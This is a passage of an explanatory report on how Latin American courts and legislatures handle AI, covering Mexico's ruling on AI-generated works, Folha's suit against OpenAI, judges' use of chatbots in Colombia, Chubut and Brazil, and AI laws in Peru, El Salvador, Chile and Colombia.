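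Mexico's legislators could have chosen a rule like the United Kingdom's, under which the author of a computer-generated work is in some cases the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. García might have had a fair claim under that rule. But the Mexican statute explicitly requires a human author, and a court that made an exception for software would have been making copyright policy. Refusing protection also has the practical advantage of preventing a company with an image generator from claiming exclusive rights over millions of pictures a day.

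Copyright may no longer restrict how people use García's avatar, but the avatar represents a real man, and the law on people's portraits still limits what others can do with his face. Valverde (2025), in *SCJN Declares AI-Generated Works Are Public Domain in Mexico*, therefore goes too far for this picture in concluding that people can use AI-generated works without restriction.

The ruling covers only works that AI makes by itself. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico says works created by AI cannot be granted copyright* (2025) reports the same limit, though its headline is broader. The ruling doesn't settle the case of a designer who draws a figure, has a model colour it and then repaints half of it, and the Court gave no percentage for deciding such cases. INDAUTOR's question to García suggests that the office will decide case by case, based on the applicant's own account of what the person and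 the AI each did.

García's case gives some support to the argument that a person who types one sentence into a chatbot is not the author of the resulting picture. The case did not address liability for harm caused by AI-made images, which is a separate question from copyright. A user can be responsible for ordering a fake nude without owning any rights in it.

### Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI

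Brazil's first high-profile case on generative AI and copyright ended before a judge decided it. On 20 August 2025, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement and unfair competition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The first major Generative AI and copyright case in Brazil*. Folha wanted OpenAI to stop collecting and using its articles without permission and to pay for past use.

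Folha made two claims against OpenAI. The first, about training, was that OpenAI had used the newspaper's content to develop its tools without authorisation or payment. The second was that OpenAI visited its website every day, got around the barriers meant to keep it out, and reproduced full articles on the day they appeared, taking readers away. MediaPost's *Brazilian Newspaper Files Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* summarises these allegations from a Reuters report. The second claim was probably easier to prove, because anybody can ask a chatbot for today's news and keep the answer, while it is much harder to show how much a finished model draws on one newspaper's archive.

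In May 2026 OpenAI announced a commercial agreement with Folha and the web portal UOL, its first with Brazilian media companies, and the lawsuit ended. The two outlets supply news in real time, and ChatGPT shows summaries of it with links to the originals. LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL* reports that the parties did not disclose the price.

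This was a sensible result for Folha, which got a contract within a year. Other publishers gained less, because they have no ruling on whether training infringes Brazilian copyright and no public price to start negotiations from. A regional newspaper that can't afford a long lawsuit against OpenAI has little to bargain with. The copyright articles of Bill 2338 would give it a right to payment, if the Chamber of Deputies keeps them.

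### How far the orders worked

| Case | Order | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires SRFP | Keep the system off until safeguards exist | Still off in August 2026 |
| ViaQuatro doors | Stop; pay compensation | Appeal court raised the sum to R$500,000 |
| São Paulo state metro | Halt facial recognition | Separate from the ViaQuatro case |
| Girardi v. Emotiv | Delete his data; regulators to assess the device | Neurorights bill remained pending |
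| T-067 | Disclose the code; issue standards for the state | Directive issued seven months later |
| Mexican avatar | None against an AI system; registration refused | Copyright office endorsed the ruling as a precedent |
| Folha v. OpenAI | None | Licensing deal |

Courts stopped a use of AI in three of these seven disputes and ordered disclosure in one. In the Emotiv case, the court ordered the deletion of data and referred the product to regulators. No court redesigned a system, though the appeal court in Buenos Aires came closest when it required bias tests but left the software itself to the city.

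In most cases where a judge ruled against the operator, the operator had skipped a step that existing law required. Buenos Aires had not set up the oversight bodies, ViaQuatro had not asked for consent, Emotiv lacked permits, and the Colombian agencies had not proved that disclosure would do harm. Judges seem comfortable enforcing such steps but much more reluctant to rule that a technology is unacceptable even when its operator follows every rule. The claimants in Buenos Aires who asked for such a ruling lost.

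Compliance with an order to stop is easier to verify than compliance with an order to build something. The suspension in Buenos Aires has held for more than four years, though it helped that the city said it had already turned the system off. Compliance is harder to verify for the bias tests, oversight and agreed audit, which are required before the system can lawfully return. The city has little reason to complete them quickly because it can keep buying cameras in the meantime.

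Colombia's inspector general and ombudsman complied with the court's order to issue a directive, and did so in a reasonable time. It helped that both are public bodies with their own interest in the subject, and that anyone can read the resulting document. By contrast, outsiders have no practical way to confirm that a company in San Francisco erased one man's recordings.

### Which rulings bind later cases

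None of these judgments applies as broadly as the Brazilian Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling on platforms, whose thesis every judge in Brazil must apply. The São Paulo rulings bind only the parties. Judges elsewhere in Brazil may find their reasoning about face detection persuasive, and the LGPD, which was not yet in force when Idec sued, now gives that reasoning a firmer legal basis. Stopping another shopping centre from using similar cameras would still require a separate lawsuit or an order from the ANPD.

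The Buenos Aires judgment protects everyone who walks past the city's cameras, because it came from a collective amparo. It does not bind other provinces or the federal police, which is one reason the technology has kept spreading in Argentina. Chile limits the reach of judgments more strictly. Under its Civil Code, rulings bind only in the case at hand, so another Emotiv customer who wants her recordings deleted would have to file her own claim, though she would probably win.

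T-067 affects more than Upegui's case because Colombian judges must follow the Constitutional Court's reasoning in similar cases or justify departing from it. The directive also applies the principle to public bodies that were not part of that case.

Mexico's ruling probably has the strongest formal effect of the group. Under the amparo statute, the reasons behind a chamber's decision bind all lower courts if at least four justices supported them. In September 2025, days after the ruling was published, a judicial reform abolished the Supreme Court's chambers and replaced the justices with elected ones who sit as a single body. The new justices can abandon the precedent if they give reasons.

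## What rules bind judges who use AI?

Judges in Latin America use AI mostly to draft rulings. Colombia, Brazil and the Argentine province of Chubut have adopted rules that make the judge who signs a ruling responsible for checking what the software produced. The rules differ on whether the judge must tell the parties about using AI, and on what happens to a ruling if the judge breaks the rules.

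### ChatGPT in an autistic boy's case

On 30 January 2023, the Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla issued a ruling that included ChatGPT 3.5's answers to his questions. The case was a tutela filed by a mother in Cartagena who could not afford her autistic son's care. She wanted his health insurer to waive patient charges and pay for transport to his therapy. She had won in December 2022, and Padilla upheld that decision. He told a radio station that judges could use such tools to help draft texts but that the aim was not to replace judges, according to La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico*.

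In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), a three-judge panel of Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case, partly to find out whether Padilla or the software had decided it. On 2 August 2024 the panel ruled that Padilla's use of ChatGPT did not invalidate his decision. Before he turned to the chatbot, he had stated his position, identified the applicable constitutional provisions and precedent, and concluded that the charges kept the boy from health care. He had also kept the family's personal data out of his questions. But the panel found that he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility.

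The panel inferred the order of Padilla's work from the order of his text, which is weak evidence because a judge can consult a chatbot before writing the reasons. A better ground for upholding the ruling is that a reader could follow its argument from the Constitution to the result without ChatGPT's answers. The main fault the panel corrected came from the first court's ruling, which ordered transport to therapy but not to specialists or tests.

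The panel then set twelve principles for all Colombian judges and court staff. The central one is that AI must not replace human reasoning in judicial decisions. Judges who use it must show clearly what they used it for and where its results appear, so that the parties can contest them. They must also understand the tool, justify the need for it and verify its answers. The panel thought banning AI from the courts would be naive, but it also did not want judges to use chatbots freely and by intuition.

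Tutela rulings normally bind only the parties, but the panel extended this ruling's effects to others. It also listed ways to challenge a ruling that a judge wrote with AI, including an appeal, a motion to annul it in the same case and a new tutela. A Colombian judge who hides the use of a chatbot therefore risks having the ruling overturned if a party finds out.

The panel gave the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which administers Colombia's courts, four months to issue guidance. In the council's survey of more than 3,000 court staff (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024), 30% said they used AI at work and 91% favoured internal guidelines. The council issued its guidelines on 16 December 2024 in *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (Higher Council of the Judiciary, 2024). A Universidad de los Andes database entry, *Acuerdo No. PCSJA24-12243 de 2024*, lists the guidelines as mandatory and in force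 nationwide.

### A conviction annulled and restored

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing cash. The judge left a chatbot's line in the written judgment, just above part IV, describing that part as re-edited, "without citations and ready to copy and paste".

Part IV rejected the defence's objections to the two most important pieces of evidence. The defence said it had never been able to check the formal records of how police collected the security camera footage. It also objected to an expert report comparing the man and his car with the images, because the report's date differed from the one the defence had been given for the examination.

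The defence had not complained about AI, but the appeal court noticed the line and annulled the conviction on its own initiative on 15 October 2025. According to Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the decisive defect was that nobody could trace the reasoning on a central point. The trial judge had not disclosed which tool he used, what he asked it to do or what citations it had removed. The appeal judges could not tell whether he had used the program to polish his own reasons or to produce the answer. Chubut's constitution requires judges to give reasons, and the appeal judges treated reasons of unknown origin as equivalent to none.

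Judges in Chubut may use AI under human control, so using it was not itself the defect. The province's top court had adopted that rule a few months earlier in its *Directivas para el Uso Ético y Responsable de Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, 2025). One of the appeal judges wrote that the stray line alone was not enough to void the judgment. The appeal court also criticised the trial judge for leaving people's names in the passage, which suggested that he had given the chatbot confidential data.

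On 13 March 2026, five months after the annulment, the top court reversed it following a complaint by the prosecutors and sent the man's original appeal to a new panel. Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* explains that a judgment is void only if a fault substantially affects constitutional guarantees or does the parties concrete harm. The court considers a judge's deliberation secret, so judges need not document the tools they used, and it says appeal courts should review the judgment's written reasons. Judges have an official duty to follow the AI rules, but breaking them does not automatically void a ruling.

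The top court has a good point that judges have always consulted books, colleagues and assistants without listing them. Annulling a judgment because a line of chatbot text was left in it mostly punishes judges who proofread badly. One of the Esquel appeal judges admitted that nobody would have discovered the chatbot without that line. But a chatbot, unlike a book, can write the part of a judgment that answers the defence. And if judges need not record their use of AI, whoever disciplines them will seldom learn when they break the rules.

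The Colombian panel's test might not have helped the defendant either. The Esquel judge had announced his verdict orally at the end of the trial, including his view that the disputed evidence was valid, and wrote the reasons later. If the test requires only that a judge decide before using the chatbot, he may well pass. Unlike in Padilla's case, though, the chatbot passage contained the only reasons the Esquel judge ever gave on those objections, so the ruling could not stand without it.

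### Brazil's risk classes

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) regulates the AI systems courts use as well as the judges who use them. Its Resolution 615, adopted in March 2025 to replace rules from 2020, sorts the courts' AI tools by risk.

- Banned tools include those that predict from personal traits whether someone will commit a crime or reoffend, rank people by their behaviour or social situation to judge how plausible their claims are, or recognise emotions from biometric data. Courts also may not use a system whose results humans cannot review.
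- High-risk tools include those that weigh evidence, interpret facts as crimes or reach conclusions about how the law applies to a particular case. They need an impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring.
- Low-risk tools transcribe hearings, handle routine procedural steps or draft supporting texts, as long as the judge supervises the draft and settles the final version.

Software that drafts whole judgments is hard to classify because it writes supporting text, which is low-risk, but also applies the law to the facts, which is high-risk. Each court classifies its own systems first and has an incentive to choose the low-risk class, although a national committee can overrule it. The low-risk class also depends on the judge's supervision, so the resolution requires the least outside checking for the systems where it relies most on the judge.

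Brazilian judges may decide whether to disclose in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but the court's system must log the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. A defendant may therefore never learn that AI drafted the response to his objections, though an auditor could find out. With such a log, the Esquel appeal judges could have answered some of the questions that they were unable to resolve.

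The CNJ's 2023 survey counted 140 AI projects in 62 courts, up from 111 the year before, though some were still in development. The number is probably higher now, because several large courts have since added generative tools. Many of the older tools sort cases. Victor, at the Supreme Court, matches appeals to general repercussion themes, and Elis, in the state of Pernambuco, screens tax enforcement claims. MARIA, which the Supreme Court launched in December 2024, drafts opinion summaries and case reports, so its output is much closer to the decision.

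| | Colombia | Brazil | Chubut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the judge tell the parties? | Yes, including where the results appear | No, but the court's system must log the use | No, according to the top court |
| Who checks the output? | The judge | The judge; auditors also check high-risk systems | The judge |
| Can a breach void the ruling? | Yes, if it violates due process | Not automatically | Only if it affects guarantees or does concrete harm |

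Colombia's rule is, in theory, the most useful of the three to a litigant, because it is the only one that gives the losing side the information it needs to object. But it depends entirely on the judge's honesty. Brazil's log is harder to evade, at least when judges use the court's own tools, but it does not record questions that a judge pastes into a chatbot on a private phone. An automatic log that the parties can see would combine the strengths of both rules and be better than either.

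### Penalties for invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers have put them in their filings. The penalties range from a reprimand to a fine.

In August 2025 an appeal court in Rosario, Argentina, found that a lawyer had cited precedents that did not exist, one of them supposedly its own. The judges in Cámara de Apelación en lo Civil y Comercial de Rosario's *Giacomino, Cesar Adrian y otros c/ Monserrat, Facundo Damian y otros* (2025) thought the lawyer had probably acted in good faith, but held that a client's consent could not release a lawyer from checking sources. The Esquel ruling describes two similar cases from the same year. An appeal court in General Roca, in Río Negro province, severely warned the lawyers and informed the bar association, while a civil court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, threw out an appeal, so the client lost it because of the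 lawyer's mistake.

In April 2026, Río Negro's top court reprimanded a lawyer for false citations in a health amparo, according to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026). Argentina has had at least four known cases of this kind since the start of 2025, and the real number must be higher, because courts find invented precedents only when someone checks the citations.

Colombia's Supreme Court went further in a 2026 ruling, AC739-2026. It fined a lawyer fifteen monthly minimum wages for a filing that relied on unchecked legal material invented by AI, and referred the lawyer for disciplinary proceedings. El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT* reports the case, though its headline refers to employees in general. In Brazil, Justice Cristiano Zanin of the Supreme Court rejected a filing with invented precedents in 2025 and notified the bar.

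Courts do not punish the use of AI as such. In August 2026, a criminal appeal court in Morón considered an appeal that a lawyer had written with generative AI, leaving parts of the conversation in the file. The court held that this was not in itself a ground for nullity and that the consequences depended on the quality of the arguments and any harm done, Diario Judicial reported. Chubut's top court had applied the same rule to a judge. The rule seems fair for lawyers, whose arguments the other side will attack anyway, but a judge's reasons get that scrutiny only if somebody appeals.

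Judges have mostly avoided personal penalties. The Esquel appeal court sent its ruling to the province's top court for possible disciplinary action, but the top court's March decision dealt only with the annulment. The provincial judicial council shelved a misconduct complaint against the same judge on 19 November 2026, but that complaint concerned other matters, such as social media posts and the sale of online courses, according to Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026).

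Another Colombian defendant, on trial for sexual offences against a child, did get a remedy. Before closing arguments, his lawyers found a draft conviction in the digital file that evaluated the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court reversed a lower court and protected his rights to due process and an impartial trial, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. The draft suggested that the court had made up its mind before hearing the defence's final argument, and it would have been just as damaging if a clerk had typed it by hand. But AI makes such drafts quick to produce, so courts may start writing them earlier.

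### Do judges check the drafts?

Every rule described here relies on a human to read and correct the draft. There is little direct evidence that busy judges do this well, and some evidence that they don't.

Part IV of the Esquel judgment said the video evidence had been played at the trial, but one of the appeal judges pointed out that the prosecutors never played it. The mistake may have come from the trial judge's own draft and not from the chatbot, since the chatbot's message left in the judgment suggests that it was revising an existing text. Either way, he signed a page that contained both the false statement and the message.

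In an earlier Brazilian case, in 2023, the CNJ began to investigate a federal judge who had signed a ruling with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge attributed the error to an overworked assistant. Courts are most tempted to adopt these tools when their staff have too much work.

These cases came to light because someone failed to check, so they cannot show how often judges do check. Surveys do not help much either. Gutiérrez and Peralta's *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* reports three surveys of Colombian court staff from 2024, but respondents to the first two had taken a course on AI and were probably more careful than their colleagues. People also tend to say they check their work even when they don't.

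The busiest known system in the region is in Río Negro. BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that the province's administrative courts issued 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings (79%) with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, up from 56% a year earlier. Most were tax enforcement orders. The judiciary's own engineers built the tool, which checks the debtor's details and the amount, looks for bankruptcy or inheritance proceedings, and drafts a ruling for the judge to sign. Processing a file now takes about three minutes, down from about an hour.

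That saves about 3,300 hours in six months but leaves judges very little time to read each file. New cases more than tripled over the same period as more municipalities began to use the system, so the courts could hardly return to the old method now. The published figures cover speed and volume, but not how often judges corrected or refused a draft.

Software probably compares a name and an amount with a database more reliably than a tired clerk does, so the Río Negro rulings are not necessarily bad. Judges signed drafts written by their assistants long before chatbots existed, and nobody measured how carefully they read them. For a tax order, the debtor's chance to object may be a better safeguard than the judge's signature. Doubt about the judge's review is much more serious when a tool answers a defendant's objections, because a fluent draft gives a hurried judge few signs that something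 is missing.

Research on other public bodies gives reason to worry. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require such oversight and concluded that people are generally unable to provide it as required. Most of that evidence concerns risk scores and similar tools, not drafts of legal text, so it may not fully apply to judges, who are trained largely to find faults in arguments.

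Courts could find out fairly cheaply whether judges check AI drafts. They could publish how often judges change or reject drafts, by type of case, but a low rate might mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. To tell which, a court could give judges mock files in which some drafts contain a wrong amount or a nonexistent precedent, and count how many of these errors they catch under a normal workload.

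For real cases, a second judge could decide a random sample of files without seeing the draft. If this check found no errors in 300 Río Negro rulings, the province could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, or fewer than 35 wrong rulings in the half-year. Brazil is best placed to run such checks nationally because Resolution 615 already requires its courts to record when generative AI helped write a ruling, and an auditor could draw the sample from those records.

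## What laws have other Latin American legislatures passed or debated?

Peru passed Latin America's first general AI law in 2023, and El Salvador followed in 2025. The official purpose of both laws is to promote AI. Peru's government later added a regulation that sorts AI uses by risk, while El Salvador's legislature offered developers protection from liability. Neither country's AI authority can fine a company. Chile and Colombia have debated stricter laws, and Argentina and Mexico still rely on older statutes.

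### Peru's classes of risk

Peru's Law 31814 has only a few articles, which set out principles and name a supervisor. As CELE, a research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, points out, the detailed rules are in a later decree. The prime minister's office published that decree, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), on 9 September 2025. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to an alert from the law firm Osterling, *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

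The decree bans what it calls "improper" uses of AI, including manipulating people with deceptive or subliminal techniques, running mass surveillance without a legal basis, and inferring someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. It also bans autonomous lethal systems in civilian settings and the use of AI to predict from a person's profile that they will commit a crime.

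The decree allows high-risk uses under conditions. These uses include managing critical infrastructure, assessing schoolchildren, hiring and firing, deciding who gets health care or a place in a social programme, and helping to diagnose patients. They also include credit assessment, which the Senate's version of Brazil's Bill 2338 leaves out. An open-ended clause adds any other use that endangers life, safety or fundamental rights and is either likely to produce discrimination or very hard for humans to supervise. The decree treats everything else as "acceptable" risk, subject only to its general rules.

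The ban on live biometric identification in public places has so many exceptions that it may restrict little. Authorities may use the technology in preliminary investigations of murder, aggravated robbery, extortion, drug trafficking, illegal mining and many other crimes. The decree doesn't require a judge's permission, unlike Bill 2338, which would require it for criminal investigations. It also forbids only real-time identification "for the categorisation" of people. Police could argue that this doesn't cover matching faces to names on a wanted list, which is not obviously categorisation.

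Companies that develop or deploy a high-risk system must tell users beforehand, in simple language, what it is for and what kinds of decisions it can make. If a decision affects human rights, they must explain the result. They must also keep an up-to-date record of the system's data sources, logic and expected effects on society. In areas such as health, finance and basic services, they must have human supervisors who are trained to guard against bias from the system's results and have the power to stop or overrule it.

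In Peru, public bodies have heavier duties than companies, and *IA en el Perú* (2025), by the digital rights group Hiperderecho, treats the two sets of duties separately. Public bodies must audit a system's security before launch and throughout its use. They must also publish the source code of publicly funded AI under a free or open licence. Peruvians should, at least in principle, be able to download such code from a government website, whereas in Colombia Juan Carlos Upegui had to go to the Constitutional Court to get the code of a pandemic app.

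The biggest difference is that a ministry must do an impact assessment before it develops or introduces a high-risk system, while for a private company the assessment is optional. A company that does one must keep the documents for at least three years, and a court or regulator can request them as evidence. The decree offers official "recognition" to companies that do an assessment, but a cautious lawyer would probably still advise a bank to skip it, or to call it something else, because the documents could be used against the bank.

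### Deadlines up to 2029

The bans have applied since January 2026, but the duties of transparency, record-keeping and supervision take effect in stages, counted from the decree's publication in September 2025.

| Deadline | Public bodies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | National government, Congress, courts, autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
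| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, the social health insurer, state companies | Transport, commerce and labour; small firms |
| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A to C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| September 2029 | None | All other uses |

The duties are optional for the remaining municipalities, depending on their resources. The order of the deadlines makes sense because hospitals and banks can do more harm than a farm that uses AI to plan irrigation. But hiring software probably falls under labour, so its deadline would be September 2027. The decree also requires public bodies to pay for everything from their existing budgets.

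### Who can punish whom in Peru

The supervisor is the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (SGTD), an office under the prime minister. It can ask for information, send recommendations and technical alerts, and give binding opinions on what the AI rules mean, but it cannot fine anyone. If a public body breaks the rules, the SGTD reports the responsible officials to the Comptroller General, which audits the state. If a company seems to have violated someone's rights, the SGTD notifies the authority that has the power to act.

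Suppose a bank in Lima refuses a woman a loan because of a model's score. Finance was in the first group, so since September 2026 the bank has had to warn applicants about the model, have trained staff who can overrule it, and keep the record. If it did none of this, she could report the bank through the government's online AI channel, or go to Indecopi, the consumer and competition agency, or to the data protection authority in the Justice Ministry.

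Indecopi could punish the bank for discriminating against a consumer, and the data protection authority could fine it for misusing her data. But if the bank only failed to keep a record of the model's logic, it's hard to see who could fine it, because the decree attaches no penalty to that duty. The threat of punishment is clearer for civil servants who ignore the decree.

A bill in the records of Peru's Congress would address part of this problem by adding an article to Law 31814 that makes breaches of the law or its regulation punishable under each sector's own penalty rules. That might not be enough, since Peruvian administrative law normally requires a statute to define the conduct an agency punishes, and the sector rules were not written with model records in mind. A list of AI infractions with a fine for each would be safer.

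Peru's Congress has been quicker to punish people who misuse AI. Law 32314, of April 2025, changed the Penal Code to cover the use of AI in committing crimes. Prosecutors can pursue someone who makes a fake video to defraud a pensioner, but the law does little about the company whose tool made the video.

### El Salvador's shield for developers

On 26 February 2025, El Salvador's legislature passed an AI law proposed by President Nayib Bukele's government. The *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025) creates a National AI Agency (ANIA) and a national register. *El Salvador*, a tracker by the law firm MoFo, lists one amendment, from July 2025, which mostly dealt with the agency's structure and finances. The president appoints ANIA's director and can dismiss them for listed causes.

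Article 19 contains the protections, which the law calls "safeguards":

- Developers and operators are not liable for the consequences when third parties misuse their tools, if they can show reasonable efforts to meet the established standards of safety, ethics and operation.
- Research, experiments and sandbox tests create no liability, even for errors, unless the company deploys the system commercially or directly interferes with users' rights.
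- Authorities should avoid injunctions that limit the use of "open domain" data for AI, as long as the use respects copyright and privacy.
- Exporters are not responsible for how people use their technology abroad, if they followed export law.

The first protection is the most important, but it falls short of full immunity because it covers only misuse by somebody else. If a man used a Salvadoran company's image generator to make a fake nude of a colleague, the company could invoke this protection. If a hospital's diagnostic system missed a tumour while doctors were using it as intended, the ordinary liability rules would apply because nobody misused the system. The company also has to prove that it made reasonable efforts, so the victim does not start with the burden of proof.

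To qualify, a company must be on the register and follow any technical rules that apply to it. It must also comply with Article 18, which covers anyone who uses AI commercially or to decide on access to rights or services. They must tell people whether an AI made or drove a decision and explain the process in understandable terms. People must also be able to contest the decision before a human who can change it.

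On paper, Article 18 is stronger than Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD because it guarantees a human reviewer and also covers decisions that people made with significant help from AI. Its weakness is that the AI law's own penalty for ignoring it is losing the safeguards, which a bank that only scores its own customers hardly needs.

### How ANIA filled in the details

On 25 August 2025, the official gazette published the agency's implementing rules, ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología*. The rules require operators to register if their AI is the controlling factor in decisions about diagnosis and treatment, credit and insurance, government benefits, admission to schools and professions, or employment where there is no meaningful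 human oversight. Real-time biometric identification in public places also requires registration. Companies that only supply general-purpose models to others don't have to register.

A registered operator in these areas must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment that includes tests for bias. But ANIA cannot demand source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces), raw training data or a third-party audit of any of them. It can ask for summaries, performance figures and statements of compliance. Its checks are meant to confirm that controls exist, without detailed technical review. If a lender's summary reported a badly designed bias test, the agency would have little chance of discovering the flaw.

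Companies can avoid much of this by getting certified. ANIA presumes that a company complies if it is certified under one of a list of international standards. The list is a little carelessly drafted, because it includes the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which is a voluntary guide that nobody issues certificates for. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, which is also on the list, check how a company manages AI. That is useful, but a well-managed company can still sell a biased model. The presumption is rebuttable, so a victim could challenge it in court.

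ANIA enforces the rules gently. It first gives a company guidance and at least 60 days to fix the problem, then sends a formal notice with technical help, then issues an order. It refers a case to another authority only for serious and repeated violations. The rules include no fines, although they offer companies in the agency's sandbox twelve months without sanctions.

Some of the rules also depart from the statute. Article 18 requires a human reviewer, but ANIA describes its guidance on human review as non-binding. The rules require notice only of harmful decisions that an AI made without meaningful human review, and they exempt law enforcement and fraud detection, among others. The statute has no such limits. A company that followed ANIA's rules might not qualify for the safeguards if it claimed them in court, because an agency's resolution cannot override a law. The same risk applies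 to "open domain" data. The statute refers to content whose owner made it available for unrestricted use, while ANIA's definition covers almost anything accessible on the internet.

El Salvador's AI law leaves the separate data protection law intact, so the country's Cybersecurity Agency, ACE, can still act against companies that misuse personal data. ACE's powers under that law are stronger than ANIA's.

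### Does the shield bring in investment?

Niubox (2025), a consultancy that surveyed the region's AI proposals, thinks that laws built around control will prevent AI from driving development in Latin America. It presents El Salvador as an alternative and credits Peru with first steps towards a balance. El Salvador's approach is understandable, because a country of about six million people cannot attract AI companies with the size of its market, and promising legal certainty costs the treasury almost nothing.

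Liability usually depends on where the harm occurs. If a company in San Salvador sells a chatbot in Brazil and it injures a Brazilian, a Brazilian judge will apply Brazilian consumer law regardless of what Article 19 says about exports. The liability shield can reliably protect the company only against claims in El Salvador, so mainly Salvadorans give something up. That may be worthwhile if the law brings in laboratories and jobs. But companies choose where to build largely based on electricity, skilled workers and taxes, so the effect of one liability clause would be hard to isolate.

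The protection for research is easier to defend because experiments that never reach the public harm few people. Bill 2338 has a similar but narrower exemption.

### Chile's data protection law missed its start date

Chile's Law 21.719, published in December 2024, replaces a 1999 data protection statute that had no specialised regulator. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 and would have been the country's strongest rule on automated decisions. 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reports that Congress instead approved a delay until 15 October 2027. The postponement was ready to become law by 19 November, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). The government still had to publish it before 1 December, but it had requested the delay and so had good reason to act quickly.

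Under Article 8 bis of the new law, people can object to decisions based on automated processing of their data, including profiling, when these have legal effects or affect them significantly. Exceptions apply for contracts, express consent and cases that another law allows, but even then the company must offer an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision. The ordinary maximum fine is 20,000 monthly tax units, or roughly US$1.5 million, but large companies that offend repeatedly can be fined up to 4% of annual revenue.

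A Chilean denied a loan by a bank's model today still has to rely on the 1999 statute and the constitutional *acción de protección*, which former senator Guido Girardi used to get his brain data deleted.

The main reason for the delay was that the regulator was not functioning. According to Marusic's *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026), the Personal Data Protection Agency should have been operating by 1 June 2026. It was still not running in late August, and associations of large companies were calling for a postponement because they could not tell how the law would work. At the start of September, the government sent Congress a bill that would have moved the date by a year, to 1 December 2027. The bill would also have adjusted the penalties during the law's first year, according to Guerrero's *Nueva Ley de Protección de Datos* (2026), a law firm's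 note.

Marcelo Drago, who heads Chile's association of data protection professionals, told the radio station Cooperativa that the state was mostly to blame for the delay of the country's data law (*Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos*, 2026). He argued that the government should have sent a new slate of names for the agency's council and got it approved, and that if a delay was unavoidable, it should have lasted six months at most. He also complained that the delay rewards companies that did nothing for two years over those that spent money to prepare.

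He is right about the incentive, but the companies also have a point, because a law that sends complaints to an agency without a council creates uncertainty for everyone. Chile postponed both the new rights and the fines, though there was a middle way. Brazil let the LGPD take effect in September 2020, when the ANPD barely existed, and delayed only the penalties until August 2021. Brazilians could use their new rights in court in the meantime.

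Congress took steps to get the agency started. The council will have five members instead of three, if the final text kept a change that Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) describes, and the president needs the Senate's agreement to appoint them. The final bill also provides for naming the councillors early, so that the agency can set its criteria before October 2027. The government had not yet appointed them when El Mostrador published the opinion column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) on 21 November. The column argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the state uses them to get the agency ready. Companies know what they will have to do, because their duties are unchanged.

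### Chile's AI bill

President Gabriel Boric's government filed Chile's general AI bill in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025, sending it to the Senate. As filed, the bill followed the EU's approach by sorting AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk, and banning the unacceptable ones. Companies would classify their own systems and would not need official approval before launch. The data protection agency would supervise companies and could fine those that used a banned system up to 20,000 monthly tax units.

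President José Antonio Kast inherited the bill when he took office in March 2026. His government asked to delay a finished data law by a year, so it seems unlikely to hurry through a second law for the same agency to enforce. Waiting also makes administrative sense, because the agency has no councillors and cannot prepare to supervise both laws. If the Senate does pass the bill soon, it would be sensible to have it take effect when the agency opens rather than on a fixed date.

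### Colombia's bills and the clock

Colombia's science minister filed the government's own general AI bill, number 442 of 2025, on 7 May 2025. Senado de Colombia's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley N° 442*, the committee report for the first debate, gives the bill's aim as the ethical and responsible development of AI. Under the Constitution, a bill lapses if it has not had its first debate by the end of the legislative year on 20 June, so this one had only about six weeks.

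The government filed another version that July. Bills must pass within two legislative years, so this one has until June 2027. It also needs support from people who did not write it, because Colombia's new Congress took office in July 2026 and its new president in August.

Colombia has no general AI law, but existing rules already limit some uses of AI. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC) can close an operation that misuses sensitive data, as it did with World's iris scans. In August 2024 it also issued instructions on personal data in AI systems. The Constitutional Court's rulings on algorithmic transparency and on judges' use of chatbots bind much of the state. Congress has also passed a narrow criminal measure, Law 2502 of 2025, which increases the penalty for impersonation when the offender uses AI.

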